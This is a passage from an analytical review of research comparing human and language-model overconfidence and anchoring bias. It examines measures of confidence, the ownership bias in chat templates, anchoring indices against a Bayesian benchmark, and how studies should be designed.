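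Inviting people to consider what information they lack reduces their overconfidence. Michael and colleagues see a "striking parallel" in the better calibration of the reasoning models, but those models differ from the chat models in many ways besides how long they reason. The direct test would add the same invitation to a single model's prompt. If the cause is the one psychologists suspect in people, confidence should fall most where the missing information matters most. A uniform drop would not be enough evidence, since any instruction to be modest might produce one, and it would worsen the underconfidence on easy questions.

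## What counts as a model's confidence

The LifeEval results are based on the percentages that models wrote down. Researchers can measure a model's confidence in at least two other ways, and the same answers can count as overconfident or underconfident depending on which measure they use.

### Three measures for one answer

Stated confidence is the most common measure, and researchers can ask for it in many forms. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question with its "previous answer" and has it choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The form greatly affects the confidence a model states. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a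 number.

Researchers can measure confidence from token probabilities without asking the model to state how confident it is. When the answer is longer than one token, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens. Five tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.59, even if the model would have made the same point in other words the rest of the time. In a variant called P(True), the researcher shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of "true" as the measure of confidence.

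Researchers measure agreement by asking the same question in many separate calls and counting how often each answer recurs. An answer that appears in six of ten runs scores 60%. The score means little at temperature 0. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) reran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o five times at that setting. Fewer than 2% of the answers changed each time, although only 35% of GPT-3.5's answers and 63% of GPT-4o's were right.

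If a model replies with a single letter at temperature 1, agreement over many runs is an estimate of the token probability. The two measures can differ when the model reasons first, because different runs may reach different answers even though the final letter is almost certain by the end of each run. Stated confidence is a further piece of generated text, and the number need not match either of the other measures.

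In an invented example, a model reasons briefly about four questions and gets three right, so its accuracy is 75%. For each question, the researcher records the model's stated confidence, the token probability of its final answer letter, and the share of ten further runs that give the same answer.

| Question | Correct? | Stated confidence (%) | Token probability (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
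| 1 | yes | 85 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 | yes | 80 | 98 | 60 |
| 3 | yes | 80 | 97 | 50 |
| 4 | no | 75 | 94 | 50 |
| Mean | 75% correct | 80 | 97 | 65 |
| Overconfidence (points) | | +5 | +22 | −10 |

The model is slightly overconfident, very overconfident or underconfident, depending on the column.

Measures of confidence also disagree in real data. On 2,487 questions in the style of US medical exams, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found that models including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B stated a confidence above 80% whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, but varied more and were more often above 80% for correct answers than for wrong ones. Depending on the measure, a study of the same answers could report that a model's confidence is almost unrelated to its accuracy or somewhat related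 to it.

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) argues that stated confidence is the true test of a model's ability to judge its own answers, because with the other measures an outside observer infers the uncertainty. Stated confidence is also the closest match to the human paradigm, in which participants report a number. Some comparisons use a different measure for the models. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), the experts rated their confidence, while the models' confidence was the difference in how predictable two versions of an abstract were to them. The study describes both groups as calibrated because higher confidence went with higher accuracy in each. That is a reasonable finding about ranking, but a difference in predictability isn't a probability of being right, so it cannot show whether the models were overconfident.

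### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Psychologists have also used "overconfidence" to mean three different things, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) set out to separate. Overestimation means thinking that you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five questions right but got three. Overplacement means overrating your performance relative to other people's. Overprecision means being too sure that a belief is accurate. For example, when people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain a figure such as the length of the Nile, fewer than half of the ranges contain it.

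Researchers cannot separate overestimation from overprecision by measuring confidence in single questions. Suppose someone is 90% sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone, but gets only 70% of such questions right. They have overestimated their performance and have also been too sure of their beliefs. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a task on which someone can be too sure of having done badly. A question with two options doesn't allow this, because anyone who was sure that "precious stone" was wrong would have chosen "liqueur". Yet about 74% of the studies of overestimation that Moore and Healy found had measured confidence in single questions.

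A score on a whole quiz does allow the separation. A student who regularly scores 6 out of 10, but each time is 95% sure of having scored between 3 and 5, underestimates herself and is overprecise. Moore and Healy therefore had 82 people spread their probability over all 11 possible scores on each of 18 ten-question quizzes. They measured overplacement as

(expected own score − expected score of another person) − (own score − the other person's score)

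People know less about others than about themselves, so their estimates for others stay closer to what they expected beforehand. Suppose everyone expects a score of 5, and then everyone scores 9 on an easy quiz. A student who guesses 8 for herself and 7 for someone else has underestimated herself by 1 but overplaced herself by (8 − 7) − (9 − 9) = 1. If everyone scores 1 on a hard quiz and she guesses 2 for herself and 3 for the other person, she has overestimated herself by 1 but underplaced herself by 1. Overestimation and overplacement can move in opposite directions, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. *Overconfidence is universal?* (2018) measured placement and precision separately in four populations and found both kinds of overconfidence inconsistent and sometimes weak.

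### People and models on the same questions

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct comparison with people. They took facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and had a program combine them by logical rules. For example, the program can derive that Haruki Murakami was influenced by Richard Brautigan from the fact that Brautigan influenced Murakami. This gave them 10,000 yes-or-no questions that were unlikely to be in any training data. For each question, five models reasoned step by step, answered, explained the answer, listed the facts they had used, and then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

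In January 2025, 588 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each answered ten questions from a checked subset of 2,000. A payment rule made it in their interest to report their confidence honestly. The main analysis left out people who gave a confidence below 50% on half or more of their questions, which raised the human average by only one or two points. The results on the subset were:

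| Respondent | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 95 | +60 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 94 | +26 |
| o1 | 81 | 96 | +15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 85 | +24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62 | 95 | +33 |
| People | 66 | 70 | +4 |

GPT-3.5 did worse than chance, which ignorance alone would not explain but a systematic error would, such as answering "no" too often. GPT-4o is a better comparison because it was right about as often as people were, though the same questions were not necessarily hard for both. The correlation between people's average confidence on a question and the models' was only 0.082, so they were mostly unsure about different questions.

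People and GPT-4o also used the response scale differently. People's confidence had a standard deviation of 20 points, against 6 for GPT-4o, and people gave themselves a 50% chance of being right in nearly 35% of their answers. This difference matters for the study's most striking claim, which concerns how accuracy changed with confidence. People were right 81% of the time when they were certain and 54% of the time when they gave 50%. GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time when it was certain, but its accuracy fell by 26 points for each 10-point drop in confidence, so it was right only about 54% of the time when it gave 90%.

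Sun and colleagues call this a "stark manifestation" of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. They argue that a model has no way of telling what is missing from its training data, so its judgment of itself gets worse as the questions get less familiar. But the Dunning-Kruger effect is a difference between people of different skill, whereas these slopes compare questions answered by one model. A steep slope can also come from the way a respondent uses the scale, because

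slope = correlation × SD(correctness) / SD(confidence)

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Working backwards from the published figures, the correlation between confidence and correctness is about 0.2 for people and between 0.25 and 0.3 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's numbers thus carried at least as much information about which answers were right, but they were squeezed into a narrow band near the top of the scale. Anyone who takes its 90% at face value will still be misled. The steep slope just isn't evidence that GPT-4o had less insight into its errors than people had into theirs.

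### Estimates for a whole test

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked for estimates of a total score, which measure overestimation without mixing it with other things, as confidence in single questions does. In three of their five studies, people and models gave an estimate before the task and again after it. The tasks were to recognize 20 rough sketches, answer 22 questions about popular culture, and answer 30 questions about a university whose data were not online. Each model did the sketch task 30 times and each set of questions 100 times.

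| Task and date | Respondent | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches, May–June 2024 | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | GPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 popular-culture questions, January–February 2025 | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
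| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| 30 university questions, March 2025 | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Haiku's estimates improved in both of its studies and Sonnet's in one, while people's did not improve on popular culture. These results are more mixed than Bittel's statement in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards.

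Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of doing a task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that models have no such experience to draw on. After the three tasks, ChatGPT estimated that it had answered 80%, 78% and 76% of the questions correctly, but its accuracy was 63%, 63% and 54%. A habit of claiming a little under 80% would explain these estimates just as well and more simply, whether or not the model learned anything from doing the tasks.

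The popular-culture questions show that the scale can matter for people too. After answering the 22 questions, participants estimated that they had got 9.7 right, fewer than the 11 they could expect from guessing. They could not have expressed this pessimism question by question, because the scale for single answers ran from 50% to 100%, and rating every answer at 50% would still imply 11 correct.

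Cash and colleagues also used a score that depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, not on how high they are. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the ratings do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the sketches, people scored 0.79, GPT-4 0.76 and Gemini 0.74. On popular culture, people scored 0.50, Sonnet 0.65 and the other models between 0.48 and 0.62. By this measure, some of the overconfident models judged their answers better than people did.

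How closely item difficulty matched between people and models depended on the task. Across the sketches, the correlation between people's accuracy and GPT-4's was 0.87. On the university questions, the correlations between people's accuracy and that of the four models ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. On the popular culture questions, no correlation was above 0.21, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The popular culture result is imprecise because there were only 22 questions, but it doesn't support the idea that the test was equally hard for people and models.

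### Answering first, and answering as someone else

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) science questions, from high-school to expert level, in groups of ten. In one version, the model answered the questions and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, which they call answer-free confidence estimation, the model only estimated how many it would get right, and answered the questions in response to a separate prompt.

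For GPT-4o, a line fitted to the average results of the nine question sets has a slope of 0.51 when the model answered first and 0.78 when it did not. A slope of 1 would mean no hard-easy effect. The other two models' estimates changed relatively little with difficulty. Xu and colleagues conclude that models are less sensitive to difficulty than people, which they take as a sign of a different mechanism. Their human data come from Moore and Healy's quizzes, where the same calculation gives a slope of 0.87. But those quizzes covered subjects such as films and sports, and average scores ranged from 7% to 89%, compared with about 38% to 95% for GPT-4o. These differences in the questions could easily explain the gap between 0.78 and 0.87, which is much smaller than the gap between the two prompts.

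On 100 short factual questions from a set called SimpleQA, the prompt even changed the sign. When GPT-4o gave its answers together with its confidence, it stated 87% on average and got 31% right. Without answering first, it estimated 25% and got 36% right, so overconfidence went from +56 points to −11. (The paper gives the second version a calibration error of 6 points, which doesn't fit these averages, since the error cannot be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.)

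Xu and colleagues also tested overplacement by asking the models how well an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person would do. Estimates were higher for the expert and lower for the layman, although the models' accuracy hardly changed when they answered in those roles. They call the expert result overplacement, but their formula subtracts the model's own overconfidence from that of the other person. With Moore and Healy's signs, it would be underplacement. The human experiment also compared participants with real people who had scores of their own, whereas the "expert" here is the same model with a different instruction. The models' estimates fit common beliefs about experts and laymen, which is different from judging their own standing. Claude 3 and Llama 3 also gave lower confidence relative to their accuracy when told to answer as a woman than as a man, while GPT-4o showed little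 difference.

### Whose answer the model is judging

People who rate an answer know whether they gave it, but a chat model has only the text to indicate whether an answer is its own. A chat template formats the conversation and marks which parts come from the user and which from the model in its role as assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether marking an answer as the user's or the model's affects the model's confidence in it. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

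The researchers placed each of the four options in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. When the answer appeared as the assistant's, confidence was higher by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with a percentage and 27 with a seven-step verbal scale. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. Average confidence was also higher for the assistant's answers on open-ended questions and mathematics problems. Since only one of the four options can be right, confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315% for the assistant's answers, depending on the measure, and between 135% and 243% for the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's therefore reduced overconfidence, but the models remained substantially overconfident.

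Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the difference an "ownership bias" and suggest that a model assigns higher confidence to its own answers because it would have produced them only if its confidence was already high. But in the main experiment the researchers assigned the answers, and three out of four were wrong. The extra confidence was therefore a response to who appeared to be speaking. That response may be sensible, because in ordinary conversations the assistant's answer is the one the model gave the highest probability, and that answer is right more often than an arbitrary option. The models were not told that the answers in the experiment had been chosen differently.

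The confidence question also differed in wording, referring to "your answer" after an assistant's answer and "the answer" after a user's. To separate the effect of wording from that of position, a researcher could test both wordings with the answer in each position, and add a condition that attributes the answer to a different model.

The finding complicates the earlier comparisons, because an overconfidence score may combine a judgment of the answer with a reaction to its apparent author. It applies most directly to the HaluEval questions in the LifeEval study, where the models had not produced the answers labeled as their own. When a model did produce the answer, its reasoning and actual preference are present along with the label. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers some evidence that the label or the commitment matters more than the content. It found that the components inside models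 that inflate stated confidence respond to the answer a model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

If a model is assessing its own knowledge, its confidence should depend on whether it would have chosen the answer itself, even when the answer is labeled as someone else's, rather than rise uniformly for every answer labeled as its own. Researchers could run the same test on people by showing them answers from an earlier session, some attributed to the wrong person. If a false label raised people's confidence about as much as it raised the model's, people and models would be alike in this respect. If people recognized their own answers and ignored the label, the same confidence score would mean different things in the two groups.

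## Anchoring: from ignoring a number to copying it

Anchoring experiments avoid the problem of measuring confidence, because respondents only have to estimate a quantity. Even so, published results for language models range from no effect to estimates that repeat the anchor. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what information the models had about the quantities and whether there was any reason to treat the anchors as reliable.

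### The effect in people

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune that looked random but was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman turned the demonstration into a standard measure. One group of students estimated 15 quantities without any anchor. The researchers then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for a second group, so both anchors were plausible guesses. Estimates made after the low and high anchors differed, on average, by about half the distance between the anchors.

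Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and adjust towards a plausible value, but stop too soon. The best evidence comes from anchors that people supply themselves. Americans who don't know when George Washington became president often start from 1776 and work forwards, and distraction makes them stop earlier.

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed selective accessibility to explain the effect of anchors that an experimenter supplies. In their account, people judging whether a monument is taller than some number of metres briefly consider that it might be exactly that tall, and think of facts that would fit. Those facts are still easy to recall when people then estimate the height. Consistent with this, Strack and Mussweiler found a weaker effect when participants compared the anchor with the height of the Brandenburg Gate and then estimated its width instead of its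 height.

A simpler possibility is that participants take the anchor as a hint, since people rarely mention a number for no reason. The wheel of fortune was a way to rule this out, but many later studies just put the number in the question.

Anchoring with a comparison question is one of the most reliable effects in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions in 36 samples, with more than 6,000 participants, and found large effects for all four. The evidence is much weaker for basic anchoring, in which participants see a number without comparing it with anything. Noel Brewer and Gretchen Chapman titled their 2002 article on it "The fragile basic anchoring effect". Several studies of language models use basic anchoring.

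### The index and a rational benchmark

Jacowitz and Kahneman's measure is the anchoring index:

index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If the anchors are 100 and 500 and the median estimates are 220 and 380, the index is 160/400 = 0.40. The index for the wheel of fortune experiment is 20/55, or about 0.36, and the average for Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions was about 0.49. The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference, 1 if the estimates moved as far as the anchors did, and negative if the estimates moved the opposite way.

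A positive index isn't necessarily a sign of error. Take a respondent whose own knowledge points to 300, and who treats the anchor as somebody's imperfect report of the same quantity. The best estimate is then a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − w) × 300 + w × anchor

w = precision of the anchor / (precision of the anchor + precision of prior knowledge)

Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so information that is usually close to the truth has high precision. With w = 0.4, the estimates are 220 after an anchor of 100 and 380 after an anchor of 500, as in the example. Prior knowledge contributes the same amount to both estimates, so subtracting one from the other leaves w × 400. Dividing this by 400, the difference between the anchors, gives an index equal to w.

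When the respondent knows a fact well, w is near 0 because their prior knowledge is precise. When the quantity is invented, w is near 1 because they have almost no prior knowledge. But a random anchor has zero precision, so w is 0 however little the respondent knows. An index of 0.40 can therefore be sensible when the anchor is reasonably informative, but it is a bias when the anchor comes from a wheel of fortune.

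The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that the respondent trusts both anchors equally. A respondent should not average in an absurd anchor. Researchers also dispute whether the human effect is irrational. Lieder and colleagues argued in 2018 that stopping early can be a reasonable use of limited thinking time, because each further adjustment takes effort and improves the estimate less than the last. The benchmark here assumes that thinking takes no effort.

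### No effect in GPT-3, a large one in GPT-4

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, found no anchoring in text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3. To get a quantity the model could not have memorized, they had it complete a line of code with the length of a random string of 40 to 60 characters. An earlier line set an unrelated variable to a number between 10 and 29 or between 71 and 90. The average estimate was 41.5 after a small number and 41.3 after a large one. In another version, the earlier line gave the length of a different string, and the estimates moved slightly in the opposite direction from anchoring, from 45.8 after a short string to 42.0 after a long one. The index was about 0 in the first version and about −0.06 in the second.

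We can infer little about the human effect from this null result. The model never had to compare the anchor with the quantity. The prompt also contained the string itself, which was far better evidence of its length than an unrelated variable, so a respondent who weighed the evidence perfectly would also have scored 0.

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, reported a substantial effect in newer models. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 questions from Play the Future, an online game in which players predict things like share prices and the weather. Each prompt contained a background fact and either a low or a high hint. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people in an earlier study of the same questions.

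These hints were often useful. Some were past values, such as Tesla's lowest or highest share price on the previous Tuesday. Others were predictions of the quantity in the question, which Lou and Sun call expert opinions. Dividing the published mean differences in GPT-4's answers by the distance between the hints gives an average of about 0.25 for past values and 0.88 for predictions. In one question about the temperature in Ottawa, the hints were predictions of 60°F and 76°F, and GPT-4o's answers differed by 15.3 of the 16 degrees. People also relied more on predictions than on past values, which is the right direction under the benchmark because a prediction of next Sunday's temperature should carry more weight than an old extreme. Whether 0.88 is too much depends on how accurate the forecasters are, and the prompt included no information about that.

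Prompts that told the models to ignore the expert's answer give better evidence of excessive reliance. By the same calculation, a respondent who obeyed would score 0, but GPT-4 scored 0.89, and GPT-4o rose from 0.78 to 0.88. This evidence is still slightly imperfect because the instruction reminded the models that the hint came from an expert.

Lou and Sun also report that anchoring was inconsistent on eight questions with "irrelevant" hints, but the irrelevant item in those questions was the background fact. One question asked how many upvotes a post would get on an internet forum and gave the forum's number of subscribers as the background fact. The anchors were the lowest and highest numbers of upvotes for the last ten posts, which are clearly relevant. The result therefore can't show that the models ignore irrelevant anchors.

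### SynAnchors

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger test called SynAnchors. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions and people filtered them. Sixty questions follow the procedure used with people. For example, the model first answers whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then estimates the number. Another 40 use the fragile version, with a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight.

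The researchers ran most models 100 times per condition. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the difference between conditions was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. For the slot-machine questions, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20% from the answer without the sentence.

| Model | Index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored (%) | Slot-machine questions anchored (%) |
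|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.618 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.606 | 63.0 | 34.2 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.590 | 58.6 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.475 | 48.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.463 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 38.3 | 29.0 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.389 | 38.5 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning on | 0.321 | 33.3 | 5.0 |
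| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7 | 15.0 |

Huang and colleagues note that human studies typically find an index between 0.4 and 0.6, and conclude that most of the models are anchored at least as strongly as people. Six of the eleven models meet that standard, all of them small or cheap models from 2024.

The scoring makes these figures hard to compare with human ones. The researchers took the absolute value of the index for each question and capped it at 1. If chance moves the index to +0.3 on one question and −0.3 on another, the signed average is 0 but the average of the absolute values is 0.3. A model with erratic answers therefore gets a positive score even if the anchors have no effect, and small models tend to be erratic. The slot-machine score has a similar problem because it counts changes in either direction, including ordinary variation between two random samples.

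Huang and colleagues deliberately picked questions whose answers the models did not know. Under the benchmark, a model that takes the number in such a question as a hint should give it real weight, and nothing in the prompt tells the model not to take it as one. Larger models might have lower scores simply because they know more about the subjects of the questions. The same explanation could apply to the two reasoning models, which are also much larger than most of the others.

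One remedy in the study, adding background knowledge to the prompt without giving away the answer, offers a rough check. If the added knowledge makes the model's own estimate more precise, the index should fall. It fell from 0.463 to 0.418 for Qwen2.5 7B but rose from 0.394 to 0.410 for Llama 3.1 8B. These small changes in opposite directions don't support the benchmark, but they aren't strong evidence against it either, because the added facts may not have narrowed down the answer.

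### Known facts and invented quantities

The clearest evidence that knowledge matters comes from *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, which in 2026 gave gpt-oss-120B estimation questions about general knowledge and about quantities the researcher had made up, such as properties of fictional commodities. The median anchoring index was 0.000 for the general-knowledge questions in every condition. For the invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. Telling the model it was in an anchoring study made almost no difference.

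Averaging the two sets would give about 0.48, almost identical to the human 0.49. The similarity would be an accident of the mix of questions, because gpt-oss-120B gave the anchor either no weight or nearly full weight in each set. Any comparison of a model's average index with a human average could produce a similar accidental match, particularly if the questions vary a lot in familiarity.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* acknowledges that the pattern fits sensible use of evidence as well as it fits a bias. In 3% to 4% of the invented questions, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

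The study also suggests that the model, unlike people, does not rely partially on an anchor when it has partial knowledge. This conclusion is premature because the study has not yet included questions on which the model knows something but not everything. Its questions covered only the two extremes, where the benchmark itself gives values near 0 and near 1.

### Certainty and accuracy

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, studied the range between ignoring a number and copying it. They tested six small Llama and Qwen models: two base models with no post-training, two instruction-tuned models, and two trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They took 50 questions from a database of human anchoring studies and put a sentence before each one about a slot machine stopping on a number. When the question was how old Gandhi was when he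 died, the number was either 64 or 79.

For each question, the researchers calculated the models' probabilities for each of nine possible answers, with and without the slot-machine sentence, instead of having the models write out an estimate. They defined certainty as the highest of the nine probabilities without the sentence. They measured the anchor's effect by adding up the absolute changes in the nine probabilities and halving the total. This gives 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other answers.

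Models shifted less toward the anchor on questions where they had been more certain. An increase of one standard deviation in certainty was associated with a shift about 0.04 smaller. After controlling for certainty, the researchers found no detectable relationship between the accuracy of the original answers and the size of the shift.

This is what the benchmark predicts for an anchor that might be informative, because w depends on how precise respondents believe their knowledge to be. Someone convinced that Gandhi died at 60 should give a hint as little weight as someone who knows he died at 78. But a number from a slot machine carries no information about Gandhi's age, so w should be 0 however certain the respondent is, and a model that gives the number more weight when unsure is making a mistake. Jacowitz and Kahneman found that people also anchor more when they are less confident, a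 parallel that Owusu and Feldman point out.

The parallel is weaker than it looks because a model turns scores into probabilities, and the same change in a score has a larger effect when the probabilities are close together. With two possible answers, a score change that raises one answer from 50% to 73% would raise it only from 5% to about 12.5% if the model strongly favored the other. Almost any system that works this way would therefore be more resistant to anchors when it was more certain, even if the anchor changed the underlying scores by the same amount every time.

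The measure of change also ignores direction. In the base models, at least 92% of the shifts were towards the anchor. In the instruction-tuned models, 78% to 86% of shifts were towards high anchors, but only 50% to 64% were towards low ones, and 50% would be expected if the anchor had no effect on direction. So for low anchors in these models, much of the measured change may have been general disturbance from an odd sentence at the start of the prompt.

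Owusu and Feldman found a stronger link between certainty and resistance in post-trained models than in base models. They suspect this is partly because the two base models use different ranges of probability, so pooling them hides the link. Within each base model, greater certainty went with smaller shifts, although the result for Qwen did not reach conventional significance.

### The same number from a random or a reliable source

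Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, varied the other part of the benchmark, how far the anchor deserves trust. The study, from November 2026, also tested the newest models. It used 50 questions with factual answers, 30 of them from SynAnchors. Jhang rejected 24 of the 60 comparison questions in SynAnchors, mostly because they had no factual answer. The high and low anchors were the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5. In one version of the prompt, the anchor came from an unrelated random-number generator. In the other, the same number came from a "reliable reference source".

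Jhang calculated the index from the logarithms of the estimates and anchors, so that it reflects ratios and not absolute differences. The high anchor was always 2.25 times the low one. An index of 0.49 means that the model's estimate was about 49% higher after the high anchor. These are the averages for each model when it gave a single estimate, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Random number | Reliable source | Difference |
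|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.16 to 0.09) | 0.43 | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.22 | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.12) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.94 to 0.98) | 0.00 | −0.04 (−1.29 to 1.10) |
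| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 0.95 (−0.23 to 2.23) | −0.37 | −1.32 (−2.83 to 0.06) |

The most informative result is from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which gave almost no weight to a random number but considerable weight to the same number from a reliable source. Its interval for random numbers ends at 0.10, far below the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune. Its index for reliable sources happens to match the human average of 0.49, but Jacowitz and Kahneman had not told their participants that the anchors were reliable. Someone who tested Sonnet only with the reliable label might wrongly conclude that it anchors as people do.

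GPT-6.1 Sol shows the same pattern, but its results are harder to interpret. In a preliminary round, Jhang found that GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini could already answer too many of the questions correctly, and therefore treated their anchoring results as descriptive. A model that can already answer a question will ignore a random number whether or not it is prone to anchoring. GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.43 may also be an average over questions it could answer, where it ignored the source, and questions it couldn't answer, where it copied the number.

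Gemini with high reasoning effort ignored both kinds of anchor. This may reflect good judgment rather than stubbornness, since the "reliable" numbers were all wrong by a factor of 1.5. With low effort, the same model gave the reliable source some weight. Longer reasoning might have helped it work out or recall the true value, which would lower w. The two intervals overlap, though, and Jhang did not test the difference.

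The figures for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 8B are too imprecise to interpret. Each model answered each question once per condition, and a single estimate that is ten times too high changes the index for that question by about 2.8. For gpt-oss-120b, the interval for random numbers runs from about −1 to +1, so the data are consistent with both ignoring random numbers and copying them. Qwen3's interval includes 0, so its average of 0.95 doesn't establish near-perfect copying. More questions and repeated calls would help narrow both intervals.

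### Varying trust and knowledge together

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* varied what the model knew but not how trustworthy the anchor was. Jhang varied how trustworthy the anchor was but not what the model knew. A test of whether a model shares the human bias has to vary both, because three quite different respondents can give the same answers in many of the conditions. The table shows the approximate index one would expect from each:

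| Source of the number | Knowledge of the quantity | Sensible weighting | Anchoring bias | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | good | 0 | near 0 | 1 |
| random | partial | 0 | above 0 | 1 |
| random | none | 0 | higher still | 1 |
| reliable | good | near 0 | near 0 | 1 |
| reliable | partial | in between | in between or higher | 1 |
| reliable | none | near 1 | near 1 | 1 |

Anchoring bias is easiest to tell from sensible weighting when the anchor is random and the respondent only partly knows the answer. General-knowledge questions that a strong model can answer are therefore useless, and so are invented quantities with an anchor that might be a genuine hint. The experiment still needs a condition where the number comes from a reliable source, because a model that ignored every number in the prompt would score 0 on random anchors, just as an unbiased model would. Only its failure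 to use the reliable number would distinguish it from the unbiased model.

For real quantities, researchers can estimate a model's uncertainty by asking each question many times without an anchor and measuring how widely the answers vary. The size of the error is a poor substitute, because a hint may have little effect on a model that is confidently wrong. Researchers also need separate calls for the anchoring test, because using the same unanchored answers to sort the questions and to measure the anchor's effect would risk the same sorting artefact as in studies of the hard-easy effect.

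Invented quantities allow more control, because the prompt can specify exactly how much the respondent knows. For example, it might state that crates from a factory weigh 300 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 100 kg, and that a scale gives a reading for one crate. The correct w is 0.8 if the scale's typical error is 50 kg, 0.5 if it is 100 kg, and 0.2 if it is 200 kg. If the number instead comes from a lottery ticket stuck to the crate, the correct w is 0. Subtracting the correct w from the observed index gives the excess reliance on the number in each condition, which is a better measure of bias than the index alone.

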